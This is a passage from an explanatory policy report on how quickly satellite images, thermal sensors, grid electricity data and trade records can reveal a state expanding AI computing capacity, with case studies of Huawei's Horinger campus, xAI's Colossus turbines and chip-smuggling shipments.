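In 2026, government policy delayed some images far longer than orbits or cloud cover did. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and journalists used commercial images to check official accounts of the strikes. On 6 March, Planet announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Within a week it had lengthened the hold to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran. On 4 April it made the hold indefinite and applied it to every image taken since 9 March. CJR reports that Planet told customers the American government had asked all imagery providers to do this voluntarily. The company could still release individual images for urgent needs or in the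 public interest.

The satellites kept taking pictures throughout. In early July, Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to the Russian-language news report *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Kener, 2026). A customer who normally received pictures within hours had therefore waited almost four months for the earliest ones. The release covered nearly 800 sites in Iran, but restrictions remained for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to a BBC report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

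The restrictions also applied outside the war zone. Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, a reseller's notice dated 6 October 2026, mentions zones in Europe and North America where sellers could not deliver high-resolution images, and says the zones had shrunk significantly in the preceding weeks.

American law lets the government order such restrictions through the licences that imaging companies must hold, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power, and CJR's account suggests it may not need to. Planet and Vantor both have large government contracts. Planet complied with a request, while Vantor tightened access under its own policies and said the government had made no explicit request.

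Users looked for substitutes, with mixed results. The Washington Post checked satellite images published by Iran against older Planet pictures and coarser European ones. It found damage to 217 structures at American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Chinese companies also offered pictures, but some Western researchers distrusted them because of their links to the armed forces, and others got no reply. Bellingcat, a group that investigates from public sources, lost its quickest means of confirmation. Its head of research, Carlos Gonzalez, said the delay mainly reduced how certain his team could be at short notice, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

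A government with its own satellites could have kept watching the region throughout, but a smaller state or an international inspectorate that relied on American companies could not. Washington could ask for the same restrictions over data centres in an AI crisis. Buying from operators in several countries would reduce that risk, and owning satellites would reduce it further. After the United States temporarily stopped sharing commercial images with Ukraine in 2025, Vantor and similar companies saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites and data, according to CJR.

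## What satellite images have shown at AI data centres, and how late

Epoch AI keeps the fullest public satellite record of AI data centres. It buys a few high-resolution images of each site and fills the gaps with free Sentinel-2 images, building permits and company statements. Epoch dates its observations, so the record also shows how long some changes went unseen when nobody was buying daily images.

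### What analysts look for

From above, AI data centres and warehouses both look like very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Cooling units, rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand on the roof or around the walls because the chips produce so much heat. Backup generators form a neat row of plainer boxes beside the building. A substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open grey slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside a building with only the cables showing.

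These features appear in a fairly regular order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, lists site clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding, then cooling equipment and substations, and finally commissioning, when the owner tests the building and brings it into service. Free images at 10 metres per pixel show cleared ground and new roofs. Identifying the equipment takes about 50 centimetres per pixel, and counting the small fans on a cooling unit takes 30 centimetres or finer. An observer can therefore notice the start of a project with free images but has to buy sharper ones towards the end to judge whether chips could be running.

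Some evidence is visible only for a while. Before the roof goes on, an image of the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold.

### From cooling units to chips

The cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

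IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead is a little above one, because the cooling also has to remove heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch then estimates the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74).

Epoch uses the factor 1.74 for servers without Nvidia chips, to account for the rest of the server and the network. To get the power per chip, Epoch usually has to infer the chip type from what the owner was probably buying at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation.

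At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 derived from a permit document. Dividing the model's figure by an assumed overhead of 1.1 would leave about 191 megawatts for computers, enough for 110,000 chips drawing 1,000 watts each.

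Most estimates are less accurate than that. According to Epoch, a unit's true capacity could be as much as double or half the model's prediction, depending on how the owner runs it. In checks against other evidence, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but Epoch tuned the model on some of the same data, so the errors at an unfamiliar site may be larger. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. For the estimate of 110,000 chips, that factor gives a range of 79,000 to 154,000.

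Changes at a single site are easier to measure than totals. If a hall with 40 cooling units gets 10 more of the same kind, its cooling capacity has risen by a quarter, whatever each unit's rating.

Misidentifying the equipment is a larger mistake. Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and so first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data halls have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

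### Two buildings at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is a good test of how late images can be, because several buildings there came into use one after another. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* is a dated log of the site that begins with the first land clearing in October 2023.

On 5 March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers, which suggested that those towers were working. There was none above Building 4, and a crane still stood over it. Vapour depends on the weather, but both buildings were observed on the same day, so the weather probably doesn't explain the difference. Epoch concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity.

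By 12 May the building was complete, cars were parked in front, and some of the cooling fans had coloured smears in the image. Satellite cameras typically record each colour at a slightly different moment, so fans show these smears only when they are turning. Epoch judged Building 4 operational, a change that had happened at some point in a 68-day window.

Building 5 took longer to detect. It was almost finished on 12 May, and Epoch judged it operational on 18 August, 98 days later. Epoch estimates that it raised the site's capacity from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. If a building started operating at a random moment in its window, the average wait for an image would be half the window, or 34 days for Building 4 and 49 for Building 5. Interpreting the image would take additional time. A six-week dash could have started and finished within either window.

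The gaps are long because a small team bought few images, and a state could make them much shorter. Epoch lists seven high-resolution images of Horinger for a project that was almost three years old. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, daily images over the 98 days would have cost $98,000. With average cloud cover, they would have cut the mean wait to under two days.

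Even with daily images, an analyst would struggle to say when the chips in a building started running, because fans may also turn during tests and a hall can fill up one rack at a time. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch's research, reports that the four buildings with dense cooling, three of them already in use, have a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Epoch checked this against the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). It then allowed for empty racks by applying the surrounding development zone's reported occupancy rate of about 76%. The result is 217 megawatts, almost exactly what Epoch projects for the site once the fourth building opens.

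If the occupancy rate is right, Huawei could add nearly a third to the site's computing capacity by filling the empty racks, without building anything new. Optical images would not show this. The rate is a published figure that Epoch could not check using satellite images.

Estimates of a data centre's computing capacity can change while the site stays the same. On 6 November 2026 Epoch lowered its figure for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Anyone watching the series for sudden changes would have to know that this was a revision and that no chips had been removed.

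At some sites, Epoch has no image showing when a building came into use, so it estimates the date with a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch assumes that fitting out each building took three months after the structure was complete, and so dates the site's increase from 21,000 to 94,000 H100-equivalents to 1 November 2025. The true date could easily be several weeks earlier or later, which would be a serious error in a warning system.

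### Ajman, where the company was ahead of its building

Company announcements could fill some gaps between images if they were reliable. The Federation of American Scientists checked them against free archive images of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, built by the regional company Khazna.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing the outline of the site and the start of a road. An image from 3 May had already shown two fenced construction yards, but there was then no public sign that they belonged to a data centre.

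On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel visible from above was only nearing completion on 22 August. Khazna's statement was at least four months ahead of the work, unless it meant something else by "steel structures", which the Federation of American Scientists says is possible. The company had promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in the April statement it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

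The comparison was made long afterwards, so it doesn't show how quickly an observer would have caught the error. The first sharp image in the series after the April statement dates from 28 May, 37 days later. An observer who relied on the original announcement would have expected the computing capacity more than a year too early, which could easily have caused a false alarm.

Ajman isn't the only case. The Financial Times used satellite analysis by SynMax to report that major American projects, including some for Microsoft and OpenAI, would miss their deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*. The companies denied it. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at that site in Tennessee. All these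 companies had commercial reasons to seem further along than they were, so none of these cases shows whether images would expose a state preparing a dash, which would want to hide its progress.

### How much notice construction gives

Build times are long compared with any of these delays. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports, based on Epoch's data, that very large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to get from construction to operation. The table combines the two Chinese sites with dates from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

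| Site | Land clearing | First building running | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayin Ulanqab, China | March 2024 | July 2025 (inferred) | 15 months |
| Stargate UAE | June 2025 | December 2026 (forecast) | 18 months |
| Horinger, China | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
| Google Omaha, United States | November 2021 | April 2024 | 28 months |

If an observer had needed two months to notice the cleared ground at Bayin Ulanqab and another two to work out what was being built, 11 months would still have remained before the first building came into use. Epoch's forecast for Stargate UAE relies on a single high-resolution image, from 16 November 2025, but even one image is useful when a project takes years.

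Satellite images give less advance notice once a data centre's shell is up. For American sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. It assumes a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Most of this work is hidden from satellites, so an image of a roofed building with its cooling in place gives at best a rough idea of the earliest date the chips could be running.

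Owners can also stop building partway through. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. At Horinger, Building 4 was complete apart from several cooling towers in February 2025, but Epoch didn't judge it operational until May 2026, nearly 15 months later. Huawei may just have been short of chips or equipment. But a country with several nearly finished buildings could bring a lot of capacity into use much faster than the usual build times suggest, and an observer who counted from when the land was cleared would expect far more notice than they got.

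### Finding sites that nobody is watching

All of this applies to sites that Epoch already knew about. Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 its catalogue covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the total has to come from estimates of chip sales.

Koopmanschap and Barten's 15% matches Epoch's figure for November 2025, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44%, across 86 sites, by mid-September 2026. Coverage nearly tripled within a year because Epoch expanded the project, so the increase is a poor guide to how long finding a particular site would take. Part of the remaining gap is deliberate, since Epoch looks mostly in the United States and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

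Epoch usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases or social media, then uses satellite images to find its exact location. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

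The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too generic, and calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". The classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe did well on larger sites, but a search of a whole country would include many more factories and warehouses to rule out.

Epoch is most likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, which can add up to a lot of computing capacity. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, a 90-megawatt site could hold 90,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger has now. Permits often give a site's address, owner and number of planned buildings, so sites are also harder to find where local authorities don't publish permits.

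Of the important cases, China is the hardest to monitor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, accurate only to within a factor of ten, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad. Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab together hold about 204,000, or 7% of that estimate. The public first learned of some very large sites from sources other than satellite images. For example, Bloomberg learned from an unnamed source that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data centre and switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. Foreign intelligence agencies may well have spotted it years earlier.

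Unusual architecture can mislead analysts even when nobody intends it to. Taipei Times (2026) reports that Huawei has a data centre in Guizhou province that resembles a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge. An analyst looking for long white halls might miss it, although it would still need cooling and a power supply.

### What optical images can establish

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the role of computing power in AI policy, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their main objection was that images reveal too little about how many chips a building holds, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation accepts that images can't show the inside of a building, but replies that they can still verify construction independently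 and support broad estimates of capacity. The Federation's author had helped to annotate Epoch's images, so this reply is partly a defence of their own method.

Later work has weakened the objection about power. Estimates for Horinger based on its cooling, substation and generators range from 230 to 304 megawatts, which is rough but enough to tell a major AI site from a minor one. Epoch's estimates for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis varied more, from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against an expected 300.

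The objection is much stronger for chips. Epoch worked out which processors Horinger contains from estimates of Huawei's sales, not from the images. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Xataka cites, so two sites with identical cooling could differ 2.5-fold in computing capacity. That gap is bigger than the usual error in the power estimate.

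Neither side claims that optical images reveal much about a site once it is running. Parked cars suggest only that staff are there. An image can show that fans are turning, as at Horinger, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that it can't show how fast, so a hall at half load may look the same as one at full load.

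## Heat and electricity as signs of a changed load

A busier data centre draws more electricity and gives off more heat, and an observer can try to measure both. A meter on the line that feeds a site would reveal a large rise in load within an hour. Thermal satellites usually take days to do so, and electricity figures for a whole region may never reveal it.

### Power in, heat out

Nearly all of a data centre's electricity becomes heat because its chips push electric charge through billions of tiny switches against resistance. The energy of the fans and pumps also becomes heat as the air and water slow down. Light leaving through fibre-optic cables carries away a negligible amount. Over an hour or more, then,

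heat given off ≈ electricity used = power for computers × overhead,

where the overhead covers cooling, power conversion and lighting. At an overhead of 1.2, a site whose computers use 100 megawatts draws 120 megawatts and gives off 120 megawatts of heat. Cooling doesn't get rid of this heat but only moves it outside, as DW, the German broadcaster, explains.

An observer who could measure all of a site's heat would know its total load, but not what the load was for. A site drawing 120 megawatts gives off the same heat whether it is training a model or answering customers. Heat doesn't even show that a site contains AI chips. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, illustrated what thermal images reveal about data centres with an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas.

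### Thermal satellites

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so they work day and night. Their pixels are usually much coarser than those of ordinary cameras.

| System | Resolution | Time between looks | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 (American, free) | 100 m | 8 days for the pair | Operating |
| ECOSTRESS (NASA, free) | About 70 m | 1–5 days, at varying hours | On the International Space Station since 2018 |
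| HotSat-2 (SatVu) | 3.5 m | No published figure for one satellite | In commercial service since June |
| FireSat (wildfire detection) | Fires of 5 × 5 m | At least twice a day | Three satellites launched in July |

A Landsat thermal pixel covers a hectare, so it may mix cooling units with roof, road and grass. If cooling units fill a tenth of a pixel and are 10°C warmer than the rest, they raise its reading by only 1°C. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of city temperatures that used Landsat images to check a simulation of Detroit, puts Landsat's accuracy at about 3°C. Comparing the site with nearby ground in the same image removes some of the error, but a modest change in load could still go unnoticed.

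Landsat's eight-day interval also depends on both satellites working. On 17 October 2025 a fault put Landsat 9's thermal sensor into safe mode, and engineers needed three days just to point the spacecraft at the ground again, according to USGS's *ECCOE Landsat Quarterly Calibration and Validation Report*. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes plans for a successor that would pass every six days. The next satellite, Landsat 10, is not due to launch until 2031, according to USGS's *Latest in Landsat June 2026* (2026).

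HotSat-2's pixels are fine enough to separate a row of cooling units from the roof around it. SatVu hopes to have ten satellites that together offer up to 20 looks a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. That is two a day for each satellite. WMO's *Satellite* record for HotSat-2 lists an orbit that crosses the equator at about noon, and therefore also at about midnight. The figure of 20 probably applies only to the best-placed sites. In 2026 customers can use only one satellite, HotSat-2, and its predecessor, HotSat-1, stopped working six months after launch, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*.

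Thermal cameras, like ordinary ones, can't see through thick cloud. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises oversight "regardless of weather", but *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), which describes a dataset on city heat, explains that clouds weaken the infrared signal and make Landsat's pixels read cooler than the ground. An unnoticed patch of cloud could therefore make a busy site look shut down.

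With average cloud cover (p = 0.45 in the waiting-time formula), the mean wait for a clear thermal image is about 14 days with the two Landsats, five with ECOSTRESS at a three-day interval, and three and a half with HotSat-2 if it can image a site every two days. FireSat's twice-daily passes would cut the wait to less than a day, and Muon Space (2026), which builds the satellites, aims for hourly passes by 2029. But a fire is hundreds of degrees hotter than a cooling unit, so FireSat's success in finding small fires is a poor guide to how well it would measure a data centre.

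SatVu's own examples show how easily an image can be released too late to give early warning. HotSat-2 photographed an oil refinery in Santiago de Cuba on 25 April 2026, two days before the Cuban government announced its first products from domestic crude, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). SatVu released the image on 7 May. The two-day lead over the announcement doesn't show how long the refinery had been running again. The delay was longer for the Rockdale image, which SatVu released in December 2025 as a view of "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, so it was already about two years old.

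### From a warm surface to a load in megawatts

Thermal images show warm surfaces, but most of a data centre's heat leaves in moving air or water vapour. A surface near room temperature radiates about 6 extra watts per square metre for each degree it warms, so 100,000 square metres of roof would radiate about 0.6 megawatts more if it warmed by 1°C. At a 100-megawatt site, this would be less than 1% of the heat, and the analyst would have to infer the rest.

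How surface temperature relates to load depends on the cooling equipment. Dry coolers blow out warm air, but cooling towers lose much of their heat by evaporating water, so they can release the same amount at a lower temperature. Removing 100 megawatts by evaporation alone would take about 3,500 tonnes of water a day. Metal roofs emit little infrared, so they look cold even when they are warm. eoPortal shows examples of this from test flights over English refineries and docks. Wind cools surfaces and bends the plume of warm air, while sunshine heats roofs whether or not any chips are running. Night images avoid most of the sun's effect, although concrete gives off stored heat for hours after dark.

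A site might pipe its waste heat to homes or a factory, which would move part of the heat signal elsewhere and reduce the load on its own coolers. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal*, model a system that would use waste heat to capture carbon dioxide from the air. An analyst who didn't know about such a system and judged from the coolers alone would underestimate the site's computing load.

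The largest published study of heat around data centres illustrates how hard it is to separate these effects. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, took satellite measurements of land temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a grid of 500-metre squares, for 8,472 data centres outside dense cities. They removed seasonal effects, averaged the readings by month and calculated

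temperature rise = this month's average − average of the previous k months.

With k = 60 months, the temperature rose by an average of 2.07°C when a site began operating, and the rise at individual sites ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. Changing k from 12 months to 120 moved the average only from 2.03°C to 2.12°C. Temperatures rose by 1°C as far as 4.5 km from a site.

Critics doubt that waste heat caused the rise. Judge (2026) argues in an Uptime Institute analysis, *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, that concrete roofs and car parks could explain all of it. He says most of the sites used only about 10 to 20 megawatts and their load built up gradually. The blogger Andy Masley calculates that exhaust heat could account for at most 3% of the observed warming.

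Arithmetic supports the critics at longer distances. Fifteen megawatts spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km comes to about 0.24 watts per square metre, roughly a thousandth of average sunlight. But the roof explanation doesn't fit the timing very well, because builders finish a roof months before the chips start. A comparison with new warehouses of the same size would help settle the matter, but Marinoni and colleagues compared each site only with its own past.

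A bigger weakness for monitoring is that the study has no data on how much power each site used, so it gives no error in megawatts. Its monthly averages would also be too slow to detect a dash. SatVu says the Rockdale image shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant, but it gives no error figure either. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research. Until somebody compares thermal images with meter readings from known sites, an analyst can have some confidence that a building has switched on, but much less that its load has risen from 150 to 180 megawatts.

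### Electricity figures, from a region to a single line

Electricity is easier to measure than heat if the observer can get close enough. The US Energy Information Administration's EIA-930 series gives hourly demand for each grid operator's territory. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, publishes similar data for each electricity market zone, often a whole country. China publishes national consumption monthly.

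| Source | What one figure covers | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| EIA-930 | One grid operator's territory | Hours |
| ENTSO-E | A country or part of one | About an hour |
| China's monthly figures | Mostly the whole country | 2–6 weeks |
| Utility filings and notices | One site or substation | Often months ahead, but for planned supply |
| Sensor near the site | One site | Minutes, once it is in place |

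The Tennessee Valley Authority's regional grid has an average demand of roughly 20,000 megawatts. Demand may change by thousands of megawatts between night and a hot afternoon, but an analyst can predict most of that change from the hour, the weekday and the weather. If the prediction is typically off by 2%, or 400 megawatts, a data centre that adds 100 megawatts changes demand by only a quarter of the usual error, so no single hour would reveal it.

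Averaging many readings helps, because independent errors partly cancel. The typical error of an average of n readings is 400/√n. For the extra 100 megawatts to be three times as large as this error, the analyst needs

n = (3 × 400 ÷ 100)² = 144 readings.

Detecting the change would take 144 independent readings. If every hour's error were independent, the analyst would have enough in six days. In practice, errors in neighboring hours are related, because a humid week raises demand hour after hour. If each day provides only one independent reading, the analyst needs 144 days, and by then ordinary growth of 1% a year would have added almost 80 megawatts. Even a clear result would show only that someone in the region was using more power.

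The same rise would be obvious on a feeder, the line that supplies a single site. If the site normally draws 200 megawatts and varies by about 5, an extra 100 is 20 times the usual variation, so one reading is enough. On a smaller grid with average demand of 4,000 megawatts and the same 2% error, the analyst would need six independent readings. On a large grid, a change of 1,200 megawatts could stand out in the first hour because it would be three times the typical error.

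These public figures give China a clearer view of the United States than the United States has of China. A 100-megawatt load uses 72 gigawatt-hours in 30 days, less than 0.01% of China's monthly consumption. If a six-week dash began on the first day of a month, that month's figure would appear only around the time it ended.

Utilities can give more useful notice because their documents often concern a single site. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image showing that one substation near xAI's Colossus data centre had a capacity of 8 megawatts and that a future one would have 150. In May 2025 it said the site was receiving 150 megawatts and expected another 150 in the autumn. A foreign analyst could have learned months ahead that supply was due to double. But the notice didn't show how much power xAI would use each day, and a state preparing a dash could keep such documents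 secret.

An observer could measure the load directly by putting a sensor near the supply line. At 230 kilovolts, an extra 100 megawatts adds about 250 amps to each conductor, and the magnetic field around the line grows in proportion. Some data centres are close enough to public land for this to work. But installing such a sensor in a rival's country would be espionage unless the rival had agreed to it. A meter installed with the rival's cooperation would be simpler and more accurate.

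### The turbines at Colossus

Even a perfect meter on the grid connection doesn't measure electricity generated on site. If a site draws 150 megawatts from the grid and begins generating another 100 megawatts itself, its load rises by two-thirds while the grid data stay the same. Gas turbines create other evidence, including exhaust stacks, fuel deliveries and a lot of extra heat. A turbine that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 300 megawatts of gas to supply 100 megawatts of power. Nearly all 300 megawatts end up as heat at the site, so an analyst who attributed all that heat to the chips would overestimate the added load threefold.

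Colossus showed in 2025 how much on-site generation can escape attention. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024. On 31 March 2025, a photographer on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, recorded 35 turbines. At an illustrative 10 megawatts each, they could have supplied 350 megawatts, more than twice the grid's supply to the site. The law center maintained that xAI had no valid permit for any of them.

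Counting the turbines didn't show how many were running. After the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were in use, the law center released thermal images that it said showed heat coming from at least 33. Because turbine exhaust is so hot, a thermal image can distinguish a running turbine from an idle one far more easily than it can show the load on a cooling unit.

After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from 19 October showed 12. Nobody has published when each turbine arrived, so the delay before the flight revealed them is uncertain and may range from days to many months. Local campaigners commissioned the flight, which would be difficult in a closed country. However, the Federation notes that satellite images could also have shown the number of turbines, and an observer who bought images every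 day could probably have noticed the extra turbines within days.

### Switching on, working harder and changing work

A site switching on for the first time is the easiest change to detect. Its cooling units, transformers and supply line all go from nearly idle to active, and analysts can compare new images with older ones. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the first two units came online on 31 July 2025, according to an industry database cited by SynMax, an American monitoring company. The builder gave the official date as 30 September, 61 days later. Regular thermal images in August could have shown the change well before that announcement. SynMax flew drones with thermal cameras over the site and called the heat "definitive evidence of live AI workloads", but heat shows only that equipment was running, which could have been for tests or bitcoin mining.

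A working site that raises its load is harder to catch. Suppose its computers use 200 megawatts when all of them are busy, and idle chips draw 30% of full power. With 60% of the chips busy, the load is

200 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 144 megawatts.

If a developer starts a dash by putting idle chips to work, the load rises by 56 megawatts. A meter on the feeder would register this at once, but a thermal satellite might miss it, or analysts might attribute it to hot weather. The developer could also hide the rise by running pointless calculations on the idle chips for months beforehand. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $67,000 a day, which is trivial compared with the price of the chips.

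If a busy site switches to different work at the same load, its power draw and heat output stay the same, except perhaps for a dip during the switch. If the dip lasted two hours and a thermal satellite could image the site every two days, the chance of imaging it during the dip would be 4%, even without clouds. A meter on the feeder would probably record the dip, but maintenance and software updates also cause dips. Training makes a site's power draw rise and fall rhythmically, and this pattern may be a better clue to what the chips are doing.

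## How late trade statistics, customs records and procurement notices show chip movements

Heat and electricity readings can begin only once chips are running. Before that, somebody has to buy, ship and install them, and a purchase from abroad creates paperwork. The earliest documents are the most precise, but usually only the companies and governments involved can read them. Most other observers have to wait for a monthly total that combines the shipment with thousands of others.

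### The papers behind one shipment

A seller shipping AI servers with controlled American chips from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia may first need an export licence from the US Commerce Department. The application names the buyer and the intended use, so the American government can learn of the deal weeks or months before the servers ship. Other governments don't normally see the application.

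Washington extended this early notice in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, a new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. One of the rule's thresholds is a data-centre capacity of 12 million in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a site needs for satellite searches to find it reliably.

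When servers are shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, the carrier issues a bill of lading, or an air waybill if they go by air, which lists the sender, the receiver and the cargo. The importer then files a customs entry in Malaysia with a product code, a quantity and a value. Malaysian officials have this information within days after the servers arrive. Outsiders may be able to buy it from a commercial database, but coverage varies by country and many air shipments are missing.

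The statistics office adds the customs entry to a monthly total. The sale appears last in the chip maker's quarterly accounts, which may give a misleading location for the chips. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore because many customers handle their invoices there, but less than 2% came from goods shipped to Singapore.

### Waiting for the monthly figures

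If an office publishes its figures r days after the end of a 30-day month, a shipment on the last day appears in them r days later, and a shipment on the first day appears r + 29 days later. The average delay is r + 14.5 days.

TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Taiwanese government figures for April were on X by 12 May 2025. They showed Malaysia importing a record $2.74 billion of graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI. A server shipped on 30 April therefore entered a public total within 12 days, and one shipped on 1 April within 41.

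The other rows below use each publisher's usual timetable, which holidays can shift by several days. Nvidia's row assumes a quarter of 91 days.

| Figures | Wait after the period ends | Shipment on the last day | Shipment on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, monthly | 12 days at most | 12 days | 41 days |
| Singapore, monthly | About 17 days | 17 days | 46 days |
| Malaysia, monthly | About 20 days | 20 days | 49 days |
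| China, monthly by product and country | About 20 days | 20 days | 49 days |
| United States, monthly | About 35 days | 35 days | 64 days |
| Nvidia, quarterly | About 31 days | 31 days | 121 days |

UN Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, is slower still because it can't publish a country's figures until the country sends them, which often takes months. Comtrade puts many countries' figures in one format, which helps analysts study old trade patterns, but the figures arrive too late to help them catch a new one.

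Trade figures can take longer to appear than the table suggests. China usually publishes its January and February figures together because of the lunar new year, so a shipment on 1 January may not enter the detailed figures until about 20 March, 78 days later. In 2025 a government shutdown delayed the American figures for August until 19 November, so a shipment on 1 August took 110 days to appear in them.

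A six-week dash that began on 1 April would end on 13 May. Taiwan would publish its April trade figures about a day before the dash ended, and America would publish its own about three weeks after. The American figures might not help anyway, because Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and a server flown from Taiwan to Malaysia does not count as an American export.

### What a monthly total hides

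Customs offices classify goods by product code, and the first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every country. Code 8471.50 covers processing units, including AI servers, ordinary web servers and some office computers. Graphics boards can fall under 8473.30, along with memory modules and other computer parts. Countries add further digits for finer categories, but those categories vary by country. If imports under a broad code normally vary by $300 million from month to month, an extra $100 million of AI servers won't stand out.

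Records of individual shipments are much more useful. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count the imports of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. According to the Thai newspaper Thairath, which relayed the count, Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025.

At that price, smugglers can work on a scale too small to show up in monthly totals. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in all, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of the eight chips in a typical AI server. One such shipment would have been 0.01% of Taiwan's April figure for Malaysia. C4ADS published its findings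 on 9 September 2026, more than eight months after the last of these shipments.

False declared values distort the count too. If an importer declares $34,000 chips at $10,000 each, an analyst who divides the total by the normal price will miss seven chips in ten. Re-exports can hide where chips end up, because Taiwan's figures may list Malaysia as the destination of a server that soon leaves for Hong Kong.

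Comparing two countries' figures for the same trade, which economists call mirror data, can expose some of these problems. The importing country usually includes freight and insurance in the value, so the expected relation is

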